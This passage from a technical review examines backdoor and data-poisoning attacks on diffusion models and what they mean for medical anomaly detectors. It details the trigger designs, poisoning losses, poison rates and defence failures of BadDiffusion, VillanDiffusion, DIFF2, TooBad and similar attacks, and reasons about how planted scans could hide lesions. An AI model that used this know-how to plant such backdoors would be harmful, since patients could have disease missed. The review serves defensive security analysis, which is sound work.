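Planting scans in the training set can hide a lesion but is a poor way to create a false one. A planted scan in which healthy tissue looks abnormal will match a healthy patient's scan poorly. On average, such scans cannot get more weight in the reconstruction than their share of the training set. At a poison rate of 0.1% and a difference of 0.5, they would shift the reconstruction of healthy tissue by at most 0.0005 on average.

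Removing or altering scans is more effective. Suppose 2% of healthy people have a harmless variation in anatomy that covers 100 pixels and differs from the usual brightness by 0.5. If the training set includes their scans, the ideal denoiser reproduces the variation at ᾱ = 0.5. If an attacker removes those scans, the denoiser substitutes the usual anatomy, and the detector flags healthy tissue. But the attacker would have to remove nearly all of them, because the ideal denoiser would usually reproduce the variation even if only 0.1% of the training set still showed it, just as it does the planted lesion.

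False lesions of this kind also arise by accident. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* reports that differences in patients' ages and in scanners can shift what a model learns as normal and increase false positives in healthy tissue. An attacker could produce the same effect by removing older people's scans from the training data.

General degradation is harder to derive, because the ideal denoiser ignores badly damaged scans. If each of a training scan's 10,000 pixels has a random error of about 0.1, the scan's log-likelihood at ᾱ = 0.5 is about 50 lower than that of an undamaged copy, so the ideal denoiser gives it practically zero weight. A real network cannot discount damaged scans this way, because it uses the same parameters for every image. Moradi and Paynabar (2025) point out in *RDDPM* that the squared error also gives large deviations extra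 influence on those parameters.

They tested this on industrial photographs of carpets and metal grids by heavily brightening random blocks in some of the training patches. With 20% of the patches corrupted, AnoDDPM had AUROCs of 0.465 and 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. It trailed the other methods at every level of corruption, but not when the training data was clean.

Damage to training data can be invisible. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) credits Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) with showing that imperceptible edits to the pixel statistics of a training set change which parts of an image a network responds to. Nobody appears to have tested whether such edits would weaken an anomaly detector.

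### Lesions that do not match

The worked example assumed that the planted lesion and the patient's lesion were identical. If they overlap only partly, the shared pixels raise the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the planted scans, and planted pixels that fall on the patient's healthy tissue lower it. For two lesions of 100 pixels each, the ratio drops from 12.5 with full overlap to zero when they share half their pixels. At a poison rate of 0.1% and ᾱ = 0.5, the lesions would need to share about 78 pixels for the planted scans to get most of the weight.

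The assumption that all training scans otherwise fit equally well is even less realistic. If two people's brains differ by about 0.1 at each of 10,000 pixels, the difference contributes 50 to the log-likelihood ratio, four times as much as the lesion. The ideal denoiser would select a training scan almost entirely by its anatomy. For a set of 1,000 small photographs, Dodson and colleagues calculated that a single image is very likely to receive more than 95% of the weight at any ᾱ above about 0.16. A detector built this way would replace the patient's brain with someone else's and raise false alarms throughout the scan.

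Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, avoid this because each output pixel depends mainly on a neighbourhood in the input. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under that restriction. It uses the same weighted average, but calculates separate weights for each pixel from the patch around it. On four small-image datasets, a version of this theory closely predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks. The median r² for the best network on each dataset was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

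The worked example is more plausible for such a network because anatomy elsewhere in the brain no longer affects the weights near the lesion. The network could also copy a lesion piece by piece wherever the patches match, even if no planted lesion has the same overall shape.

Convolutional networks also tend to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The version of the theory that includes this weights patches from every position together, so a lesion planted in one place could help to hide a lesion somewhere else. But this also adds many more healthy patches. If a slice has 10,000 positions and healthy tissue looks alike at all of them, the planted patch's share of the patches falls from one in a thousand to one in ten million, and at ᾱ = 0.5 it would get only about 3% of the weight.

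It is unclear which version better describes a brain detector. Kamb and Ganguli found that, on photographs of faces, the version tied to position better predicted the results of the U-Net, the type of network that most diffusion models use. Brain slices aligned to a template also have their features in consistent places, so position may matter for them too. The theory is less accurate for U-Nets with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, with a median r² of about 0.77 on one set of photographs.

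### Networks that generalise

With enough data, real networks do not memorise their training images as the ideal denoiser does. Dodson and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 photographs and another on 50,000. The first copied a training image in 92.2% of its samples, and the second in none. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset often generate near-identical images from the same starting noise. This suggests that a network trained on plenty of data depends little on any individual scan.

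*Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* compared the output of a brain MRI generator with its training data. The paper did not consider the output memorised, but the synthetic tumours resembled training examples more than the synthetic healthy anatomy did. It suggests that tumours are more prone to memorisation because their shapes and locations are more distinctive. A detector might therefore generalise well on healthy brains and still copy a rare lesion planted in its training data.

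Many medical training sets are also small enough for memorisation to be a concern. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained generators on four sets of scans. On average, 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of patient data, counting near-copies such as rotated versions. For brain MRI, with 1,000 training images, the share was 37.3% for one model and 51.0% for another. Larger datasets and smaller networks reduced copying, while excessive training increased it. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) similarly found that predictions moved closer to the training data with longer training and in larger models.

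Copying also depends on the noise level. Dodson and colleagues' small-data model copied most at ᾱ between about 0.03 and 0.45, after conversion from their noise scale. Anomaly detectors commonly use steps 250 to 500, where ᾱ falls from about 0.52 to 0.08. The overlap may be partly a coincidence, since the range where copying peaks depends on how much the training images differ. But it is a reason to test detectors for copying at the noise levels they use.

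### Evidence from contaminated training sets

Clean models also differ from the ideal denoiser by copying lesions when the noise is low, as the previous section explained. A test for contamination therefore needs a model trained on clean data for comparison.

The closest medical test used an autoencoder rather than a diffusion model and involved no attacker. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) added brain tumour scans to a training set of 600 healthy ones. The AUROC for telling whole scans with tumours from healthy scans fell from 0.935 to 0.889 with about 3% tumour scans, 0.835 with 6% and 0.804 with 12%. The model increasingly reconstructed tumours. The training and test tumours came from different patients, so an exact match was evidently not needed for this to happen.

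Some of the decline may instead be due to where the scans came from. All the tumour scans came from BraTS, and all the healthy ones came from two other collections. Adding BraTS scans to the training set also taught the model what BraTS scans look like, which would make the test scans seem less unusual even if it had not learned to copy tumours.

Moradi and Paynabar ran a similar test with a diffusion model that used 250 noising steps. They trained it on 4,096 photographs of normal objects and materials and 957 of defective ones. Its AUROC was 0.76 for the defect types in the training set and 0.69 for new types. The first figure should have been lower than the second if the model had simply learned to copy the defects it had seen. But there were only five new types, and they may have been harder to find anyway.

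A better test would be to train one detector with planted lesions and one without, then compare them on the same patients at several noise levels. They should differ most at intermediate noise, because both would copy the lesion at low noise and remove it at high noise.

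## Backdoor experiments with triggers in the starting noise

The attacker in the previous section could alter only the training scans. In the best-known backdoor attacks on diffusion models, the attacker also controls the training loss and mixes the trigger into the random noise from which a generator starts. All the experiments described here used ordinary images, so they show what a backdoored generator can do, but their relevance to an anomaly detector needs a separate argument.

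### How BadDiffusion works

In an attack they named BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues trained a network to turn pure noise into realistic images as usual, but to turn noise containing a trigger into the attacker's target image. With an eyeglasses trigger, they made a face generator produce a cat.

Let y be the target and r a training image with the trigger stamped on it. For poisoned examples, the attacker replaces the usual noising formula with

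x'_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

At step 0, this is the target. As t rises, the stamped image r gradually replaces the target, and by step 1,000 almost nothing remains but r and noise. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and runs the normal DDPM sampler.

The loss has two parts. Clean examples keep the standard loss. For poisoned examples it becomes

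L_p = ‖ε + c_t·r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖², with c_t = (1−√(1−β_t))·√(1−ᾱ_t)/β_t

The number c_t is close to half of √(1−ᾱ_t). The network therefore learns to predict a fraction of r as part of the noise, and the sampler removes that fraction along with the real noise. Over many steps, this removes r and leaves y.

An attacker can fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two public models released by Google. One generates 32 × 32 photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and they fine-tuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The other generates 256 × 256 faces like those in CelebA-HQ, and they fine-tuned it for 100 epochs.

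### How much poisoning it takes

Chou and colleagues concluded that a poison rate of 5% (2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10) is enough for most triggers and targets, but their results only partly support this. They tried two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets each, and measured how closely the output matched the target using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 is an exact copy. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.27 and 0.65 at a 5% poison rate, and all scored above 0.91 at 10%.

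A 5% rate did work with much more training. Two models trained from scratch for 400 epochs reached an SSIM of at least 0.999. The quick fine-tuning that lets the attack run with little compute was not enough at this rate.

On images of faces, a rate of 20% with the eyeglasses trigger reduced the mean squared error between output and target from 0.385 to 0.003. With a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, the same rate reduced the error only from 0.252 to 0.066, and the error did not fall to 0.001 until the rate was 30%.

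The triggers were large. The standard grey box was 14 pixels wide and covered about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image. In a separate test with the hat as the target, widening the box to 18 pixels raised the SSIM from 0.31 to 0.94, and shrinking it to 4 pixels lowered it to 0.03. The SSIM showed no such clear pattern when the size of the stop sign changed.

Ordinary quality checks would not have exposed these models. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. The original CIFAR-10 model scored 14.8, and the versions with a 10% poison rate scored between 7.4 and 11.0, so a user who compared the scores would have preferred a backdoored model. The extra training probably explains the improvement.

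### Neuron pruning and clipping

Chou and colleagues tested two defences. One, adversarial neuron pruning, was designed for classifiers. It perturbs a model's weights, which is expected to make a backdoored model reveal its target. The original version made the training gradients explode, so they had to modify it, and the modified version was very sensitive to the learning rate. Sometimes the image it recovered was black.

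The other defence clips the estimated clean image, x̂_0, to the valid pixel range of −1 to 1 at every denoising step. With the grey box as the trigger, the hat as the target and a 10% poison rate, clipping cut the SSIM from 0.97 to 0.28 and left the FID at 8.8.

Chou and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but the loss suggests one. If the network predicts ε + c_t·r perfectly, the estimate of the clean image is roughly

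x̂_0 = y + r·(1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)

At step 1,000, r is multiplied by nearly 80. The attack depends on passing the resulting large values to the next step, but clipping removes them.

Clipping does not protect every sampler. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), by the same team, generalised the attack and applied clipping to a range of deterministic samplers. Most of the backdoors survived, and the quality of clean images fell.

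### More samplers and more kinds of target

BadDiffusion largely fails with deterministic samplers. With the stop sign as both trigger and target, Chou and colleagues measured an error of 0.128 under DDIM at a 10% poison rate, compared with 0.009 under the original sampler and 0.148 for a clean model.

VillanDiffusion corrects this by showing that a deterministic sampler needs a correction twice as large, so c_t has to be about √(1−ᾱ_t). The estimate of the clean image then becomes y − (1−√ᾱ_t)·r, which stays between −2 and 2. That may be why clipping does so little against this attack. The attacker sets the loss for either deterministic or stochastic samplers, and poisoning about 10% of the training data was enough on CIFAR-10. Chou and colleagues also backdoored latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images.

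VillanDiffusion also covers text-to-image models. The attackers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce the target image when a particular word ended the caption. They didn't change the text encoder, which turns captions into numbers, so the trigger word had to change the encoded caption enough for the model to detect it. "Mignneko" worked on both datasets they tried, one of faces and one of Pokémon. "Anonymous" worked on the face captions but poorly on the Pokémon captions, where it barely changed the encoding.

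*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) showed that the target can be a whole class of images as well as a single picture. The trigger was either an image of Hello Kitty blended into the starting noise or a white square in its corner. When the target was a class already in the training data, the blended trigger made a CIFAR-10 model produce images that a classifier labelled as horses 90.1% of the time, about the same rate as for real photographs of horses. When the target was a class new to the model, the handwritten digit 8, the success rate was 99.3%. When the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, the model reproduced it almost pixel for pixel.

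The FID on clean noise rose from 4.60 to at most 4.81. However, TrojDiff needs a special sampling procedure for triggered noise that accounts for the trigger at every step, so the attacker must control the sampling code as well as the model.

### Fainter triggers and lower poison rates

In *UIBDiffusion* (2025), Han, Zhao and colleagues replaced the visible box or stop sign with a faint pattern spread across the image. They trained a small network to produce a pattern that misleads an ordinary image classifier, then used that pattern as the trigger with VillanDiffusion's loss. On CIFAR-10, the pattern changed no pixel by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time.

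The paper also gives the SSIM on CIFAR-10 for three attacks at lower rates:

| Poison rate | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.96 |
| 4% | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The exact thresholds are less reliable than the ranking. BadDiffusion's SSIM of 0.99 at a 5% poisoning rate is far above the 0.27 to 0.65 in its original paper, perhaps because Han and colleagues followed VillanDiffusion's longer training. They also report a success rate of only 56% for VillanDiffusion at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with its SSIM of 0.99.

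UIBDiffusion worked with all 11 samplers tested, some random and some deterministic. However, its loss has a setting for the type of sampler, so one set of weights may not work equally well with both types. The attack also evaded two defences designed for diffusion models, which a later section covers.

*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) uses the lowest poison rates so far. Truong and Le noticed that some triggers are much easier to implant than others. Before any poisoning, they searched for a trigger that already pushed a clean model's output towards the target, while limiting its strength and the number of pixels it changed. This left the model with less to learn during the poisoned training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5%, which is 250 images. At a rate of 5%, the success rate reached nearly 100% within three to five epochs.

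Truong and Le state that earlier attacks, including UIBDiffusion, need poisoning rates of about 10% to 30%. However, UIBDiffusion has an SSIM of 0.96 at a 2% rate in the table, so the improvement over it is probably smaller than those figures suggest.

In TooBad the attacker still fine-tunes the model with an altered loss and then publishes it, so the 0.5% rate does not show that someone who only contributes a few scans could plant such a backdoor. An attacker who publishes the model can poison as much data as they like, so a low rate mainly saves time and leaves fewer traces in the model.

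Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *BadRSSD* (2026), attacked a different product of diffusion training, the internal features a network learns by denoising images. Some researchers train networks this way to use those features for tasks such as classification. BadRSSD trains the network to give an image with the trigger nearly the same internal features as a target image, and denoising then turns it into the target. The trigger is a patch of random noise in the corner of the image, which is closer to what a detector would receive than a trigger in the starting noise.

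With 5% poisoning, the success rate ranged from 87% to 95% across datasets. When the attackers pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested on faces, accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.6% to 84.9%. The success rate was 92% with the DDPM sampler but only 72% with DDIM.

These success rates look generous because the mean squared error between output and target was between 0.08 and 0.18, similar to many of BadDiffusion's partial successes at 5% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues themselves describe the backdoor as partial at 5% and complete at 10% to 20%.

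### Who controls the starting noise?

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) object in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that an attacker cannot access the starting noise of a model running on someone else's machine. They argue that an attack that depends on a trigger in this noise, however well hidden, has "little practical value" unless the backdoor can also activate naturally at a rate the attacker controls. Their own attack on image generators is designed to activate in this way.

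The objection is at least as strong for a hospital, because the detector's own software usually draws the noise. A supplier who provides both the model and the code could bias the noise, but could also raise the detection threshold or return an empty anomaly map instead. A backdoor would be easier to hide, because the change to the noise could be small and a code reviewer cannot interpret a network's weights. A hospital could prevent this by generating the noise with code it trusts.

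A trigger could enter some detectors in other ways. The early detector in *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection* derives its noise from the scan, so anyone who can alter the scan can also influence the noise. Diff3M, the chest X-ray detector, also takes health records as input, and these might carry a trigger much as a caption does. No one appears to have tested either possibility.

A backdoor could also activate by chance. Aiken and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DevilDiffusion, that relies on rare samples of ordinary noise containing the trigger pattern. A detector with such a backdoor would occasionally miss a lesion without anyone interfering at the hospital. The attacker could not choose the patient, and running the detector again with new noise would usually reveal the lesion.

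### Why success with a generator may not carry over

Suppose that the trigger is in the patient's scan instead of the starting noise, as it would be for most attackers. The detector noises the scan by the usual formula, so at step t* the network receives

√ᾱ·r + √(1−ᾱ)·ε

where r is now the scan with the trigger. BadDiffusion never trains on this mixture. The amount of noise is the same, but the rest differs:

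| Step | Detector: weight on r | BadDiffusion: weight on r | BadDiffusion: weight on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 368 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

A generator starts denoising at step 1,000, where the attacker can supply r at nearly full strength and the target contributes very little, but a detector starts at an intermediate step. BadDiffusion's training examples at that step already contain a good deal of the target, while the patient's scan contains none.

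The ideal denoiser from the previous section shows roughly how much this matters. Consider a slice of 10,000 pixels at step 368, where the weights on r are equal. Suppose the trigger changes 400 pixels by 0.5, and the target's pixels are typically 0.5 above or below zero. Unlike BadDiffusion's poisoned examples, the detector's input lacks the half-strength target across the whole slice. It differs from ordinary noised scans only by the trigger. If the anatomy matches equally well in both cases, the input's log-likelihood is about 400 higher under the ordinary scans. The ideal network would therefore ignore the trigger and reconstruct the scan as usual.

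An attacker hiding a lesion would also need a different target, the patient's own scan. None of the attacks above has a target that changes with every patient. Putting y = r into BadDiffusion's formula gives r + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, which is closer to the detector's input but still has the scan at full brightness, whereas the detector would dim it by 28% at step 250.

An attacker who knew the victim was a detector could avoid the mismatch by training with the detector's noising formula. The attack would then resemble the planted lesions of the previous section, except that a trigger would control when the model copies them. BadDiffusion's success rates can't be used to predict how well this would work.

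TrojDiff is a closer match if an attacker tampers with the code that draws a detector's noise, which again requires access to the detector's software. Its poisoned examples have the form √ᾱ·y + √(1−ᾱ)·(μ + γ·ε), where μ is the trigger and γ reduces the noise to make room for it. After such tampering, the detector's network would receive exactly this mixture, with the patient's scan in place of y.

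Aiken and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on starting partway through denoising. They limited their trigger to different parts of the process and found that it largely failed when confined to the last 500 of 1,000 steps, the range detectors usually use. They concluded that the late steps have too little influence to produce the target reliably. But their model had to create something that was not in the image, while a backdoored detector would only have to preserve a lesion that was already partly visible, which should be easier. BadDiffusion also tests its attack on damaged images, and the next section covers that experiment along with other triggers in the input image.

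Newer triggers might still survive the detector's noise even though they are faint. On 256 × 256 colour images, UIBDiffusion's trigger has a total size (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 12.74. A greyscale slice has a third as many values, so a similar trigger would measure about 7.4. At ᾱ = 0.5, it would stand out from the noise by at least 7.4 standard deviations, more than twice the 3.3 that a trigger needed in the previous section's example. At ᾱ = 0.1, it would stand out by about 2.5.

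## Backdoor experiments with triggers in the input image

The attacks in the previous section hid their triggers in the starting noise, which someone attacking a hospital can rarely access. Other researchers have put the trigger in the model's input image. One of their attacks targets a procedure that adds a limited amount of noise to an image and then removes it, as a diffusion-based anomaly detector does. None of these experiments used a diffusion model to look for disease, so we can only infer that such an attack could cause a missed lesion.

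### How DIFF2 works

Purification protects an image classifier against small changes that an attacker makes to its input. The defender adds noise to each image to mask these changes, and a diffusion model removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues designed DIFF2, a backdoor for such diffusion models that makes purification leave the attacker's pattern in place.

The attacker first creates the trigger, a single pattern r that can be blended into any image x:

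x_r = (1−α)·x + α·r

The default α is 0.05. The pattern covers the whole image, but if r stays within the normal range of pixel values, no pixel changes by more than 5% of that range. The attacker can't access the victim's classifier, so they optimise r on a substitute classifier until it mislabels images that contain the pattern. A clean diffusion model would remove the pattern.

The attacker then fine-tunes the diffusion model to keep it, using the loss

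L = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε, t)‖² + λ·‖ε* − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x_r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε*, t)‖²

where ε and ε* are random noise and λ sets the weight of the second term. Both terms are the standard training loss, the first on clean images and the second on images with the trigger. The model learns to return a triggered image with the trigger still in it. Li and colleagues call this design symmetric, because the intended output is the same as the input.

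Symmetry protects clean performance because the model does the same job on clean and triggered images. Li and colleagues also tried an asymmetric version, in which the trigger was a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and the model had to add the misleading pattern itself. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, compared with 89.0% for DIFF2, and training often collapsed. Making a different trigger for every image gave a clean accuracy of only 47.6%.

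Purification uses little noise, because too much would destroy the content of the image. The backdoor therefore only has to work at low noise levels, and DIFF2 trains on triggered images only at the first 300 of the 1,000 steps. Anomaly detectors usually use steps 250 to 500, so a backdoor trained this way would cover only the lower end of their range. An attacker who knew the detector's noise level could presumably also train on later steps.

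### Results against purification

In the main tests, purification added noise up to step 75, where ᾱ is about 0.94 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave a triggered image any wrong label.

| Images | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, DIFF2 | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, DIFF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% | 81.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
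| CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 94.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| CelebA faces | 37.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

The successes against the clean model are mostly the classifier's ordinary mistakes. DIFF2 succeeded 78.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. On larger ImageNet photographs (256 × 256 pixels), it caused a wrong label 74.2% of the time with one common classifier.

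The attack's success rate depended heavily on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time against three convolutional networks but only 35.4% of the time against a vision transformer. The diffusion model was the same, so the transformer was probably less vulnerable. An anomaly detector has no classifier, so an attack on it depends on how much of the pattern survives, which these success rates measure only indirectly.

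DIFF2 also worked when the diffusion model estimated the clean image in a single pass, as the Behrendt group's conditioned detector does. DIFF2's success rate was 88.9% with a single pass, higher than with step-by-step denoising.

Li and colleagues also attacked certification, a related defence that denoises many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote on the classifier's answers. The vote can prove that no change below a given size would alter the result. With 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image, the attack reduced the share of triggered images with a provably correct answer from 59.8% to 8.7%, but the share of clean images only from 61.4% to 59.8%. Voting over thousands of noisy copies did not protect the classifier, so rerunning a backdoored detector with fresh noise might not reveal the backdoor either.

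All these tests used less noise than most detectors do. Success stayed near 78% as purification went from step 25 to 125, and the certification test used ᾱ = 0.8, or about step 145. At these noise levels, even a clean detector would keep most lesions. More noise should weaken a faint trigger, as the earlier calculations showed. In a slice of 10,000 pixels, a pattern that changed every pixel by 0.05 would stand out from the noise by about 5 standard deviations at step 250, but only about 1.5 at step 500.

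The pattern also had to be large. Shrinking it from the full 32 × 32 pixel image to 16 × 16 pixels cut the success rate from about 80% to about 10%, no better than with a clean model. Li and colleagues suggest that noise washes out a smaller pattern more easily, though a smaller pattern may also be worse at misleading the classifier. The 5 × 5 patch in the asymmetric version succeeded 87.3% of the time, so small triggers can survive purification if the attacker accepts the loss of clean accuracy.

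Li and colleagues also adapted TrojDiff, an attack designed for starting noise, to purification. One version succeeded 61.1% of the time but cut clean accuracy to 59.0%, and the other cut it to 23.4%. These results support the doubts raised in the previous section about applying findings on generators to models that take an image as input.

### Poisoning the data alone

The attacker may not need to control training, because DIFF2's loss is the standard loss on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Li and colleagues tested this in a setting where the attacker adds the trigger to some CIFAR-10 images and a victim then fine-tunes a clean model on the dataset in the usual way.

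| Poison rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

If these rates refer to the full training set of 50,000 images, 0.3% is 150 images and 2% is 1,000. BadDiffusion needed a rate of about 10% with fine-tuning, even though its attackers also changed the loss. DIFF2 probably needs a lower rate because the model only has to keep a faint addition to an image it can already reconstruct.

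Of the diffusion model experiments covered so far, this one most closely resembles the situation of an insider who contributes scans to a training set. If those scans were healthy, this would be a clean-label attack, but the insider would still have to get the pattern into the patient's scan. The experiment used only small photographs and light noise, and it started from a clean pretrained model, whereas many medical detectors are trained from scratch.

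### Countermeasures to DIFF2

Most of the defences that Li and colleagues tried either failed or reduced accuracy too much. One limited how far purification could change any pixel. With a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary adversarial images dropped to 33.4%. Adversarial neuron pruning, described in the previous section, brought the attack's success rate below 20%, but by then clean accuracy was below 25%.

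Training the classifier on adversarial examples worked better at first, cutting the success rate to 22–28%. An attacker who expected this defence could raise the rate to 50–62% by using a stronger trigger (α = 0.2) and a substitute classifier trained in the same way. The defence would not help an anomaly detector, which has no classifier to retrain.

Li and colleagues also proposed a test for detecting the backdoor. The defender adds noise to clean images all the way to step 1,000, has the suspect model denoise them, and classifies the results. A backdoored model should put the trigger into some of its outputs, which would push the classifier towards the attacker's label and make its predictions less varied. On 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, the test clearly separated the two groups when the attacker wanted one particular label, but the groups overlapped when the attacker would accept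 any wrong label.

A hospital could try something similar without a classifier by generating many scans from noise and looking for a recurring pattern. Nobody appears to have tested this. If 1% of a detector's training data were poisoned and the detector reproduced that data faithfully, only about one in a hundred generated scans would contain the pattern.

### Would the lesion survive along with the trigger?

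Suppose an attacker adds a DIFF2 pattern to some of the healthy scans used to train an anomaly detector. The detector learns to return these scans unchanged, including the pattern, so the anomaly map would be empty for a healthy patient whose scan contains the pattern. For the map to be empty for a patient with a lesion, the model would also have to return the lesion, but its training scans contained no lesions. Training does not encourage this, because the model can achieve a low loss on every triggered training scan by restoring healthy anatomy and the pattern. The ideal denoiser described earlier would keep the pattern and remove the lesion.

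A real network might learn a cruder rule, such as changing less of the image whenever the pattern is present, which would also preserve a lesion. The purification experiments cannot show whether this happens, because their images contained no abnormality for the model to remove. The missing experiment would be to train a detector on healthy scans, some with the pattern, and then compare its anomaly maps for the same lesions with and without the pattern.

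*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) provides some evidence from an attack on another kind of detector, DeepSAD, which converts each image into a list of features and flags it if the features lie too far from the centre of the normal images. In each test, one class of image counted as normal and the other nine as abnormal. The training set had 4,500 normal images and 500 labelled abnormal ones. The trigger was a white square in each corner, and the attack succeeded if the detector classified an abnormal image containing the trigger as normal.

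The experiments compared three ways of planting the backdoor. The first adds the trigger to normal images and doesn't change the loss. The second, based on BadNets, adds it to abnormal images and labels them normal. The third, BadSAD, adds it to normal images and also changes the loss, so that triggered images stay close to normal ones and abnormal images don't move too far away.

| Dataset | No attack | Trigger on normal images, standard loss | Trigger on abnormal images labelled normal, standard loss | BadSAD |
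|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0% | 4.3% | 84.8% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.3% | 18.5% | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6% | 54.6% | 71.0% | 86.7% |

Adding the trigger only to normal images corresponds to putting the DIFF2 pattern on healthy scans. It had little effect on MNIST, but it doubled the share of missed anomalies on CIFAR-10, where the detector was already much weaker. Training a detector to treat a trigger as normal evidently does not reliably make it overlook everything else in the image. Mislabelled abnormal images worked much better. In medical imaging, an attacker would have to plant scans with both a lesion and the trigger among the healthy ones, where a careful radiologist could find them.

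These figures can't be applied directly to diffusion detectors. DeepSAD learns to separate normal images from abnormal ones using labelled abnormal examples, which most diffusion detectors don't have. BadSAD also requires the attacker to control training. It reduced the AUROC on clean images from 77.4% to 67.5% on CIFAR-10, a loss that an acceptance test might catch, but only from 97.6% to 96.2% on MNIST.

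Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a defender could stop BadSAD by moving the detection threshold. On MNIST, the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time at thresholds from 0.3 to 1.1 times the original. Removing part of the trigger did not reliably stop the attack either. With only one of the four squares, the attack succeeded between 61% and 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the class, although its success rate on MNIST was sometimes as low as 1%. Cropping a scan might therefore remove part of a trigger without disabling the backdoor.

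### Detectors that fill in a masked region

Some detectors, such as AutoDDPM and the latent detector of Pinaya and colleagues, mask a suspicious region and fill it in. A trigger outside the mask could influence the model throughout this process. The patch-based detector from the Behrendt group has a similar weakness because its network receives the area around each patch without noise.

Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion on inpainting, the repair of damaged images. They used a CIFAR-10 model with a 10% poison rate and a stop sign as the trigger, and damaged 2,048 images by adding noise, removing lines or removing a box. The model repaired images without the trigger and produced the target picture when the trigger was present. The paper shows examples but gives no success rate. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a backdoor trained to respond to a trigger in the starting noise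 can sometimes respond to one in an input image.

A backdoor of this kind would have trouble hiding a lesion at the filling stage, because the mask has already removed the lesion and the model would have to generate diseased tissue that matched the original. The attacker would do better to alter the provisional anomaly map so that the mask never covers the lesion. Both detectors use the diffusion model to make that map, but no one appears to have tested such an attack.

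### Networks that turn one image into another

In DIFF2, the target is the triggered image itself, so it changes with every image, unlike the targets in the previous section's attacks on generators. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides another example, using networks that remove noise or sharpen images but are not diffusion models. The attacker controls the training.

Their first attack had a fixed target, a picture of a bug. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. When the trigger was present, five denoising networks reproduced the bug almost exactly, with an SSIM above 0.998. The SSIM of clean outputs changed by only about 0.01.

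In the second attack, the target was the correctly denoised image plus a faint pattern that misleads classifiers. The attack succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on ImageNet, depending on the denoiser and the classifier. The classifiers would have misclassified some of those images anyway, since they correctly classified only 63% to 72% of clean denoised images. Still, the networks learned to reproduce each image faithfully apart from one small, chosen change. Hiding a lesion would take similar control, though the network would have to keep an abnormality that it normally removes.

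The backdoor from the first attack also survived fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored denoisers for 50 epochs on a set of clean images one-tenth the size of the original training set, but the SSIM with the bug picture stayed at 0.998 or higher. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on a hospital's own scans may therefore not remove a backdoor.

*MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a type of diffusion model called a bridge, which starts from the input image instead of from noise. It notes that others have used bridges to sharpen medical images. A bridge trains on pairs of input and output images and on blends of the two. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor without changing the loss formula by including pairs in which the input contains a small patch and the output is the attacker's target image.

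They tested this on CelebA, with a model that enlarged faces from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels. An ordinary bridge with one backdoor averaged a 32.8% success rate across three attacks. It had learned only one of them, so it probably succeeded about 98% of the time on that one. But its clean images got worse, with the FID rising from 72.6 to 132.8. This fits the explanation for DIFF2's symmetry, since the bridge had to turn nearly identical inputs into very different outputs.

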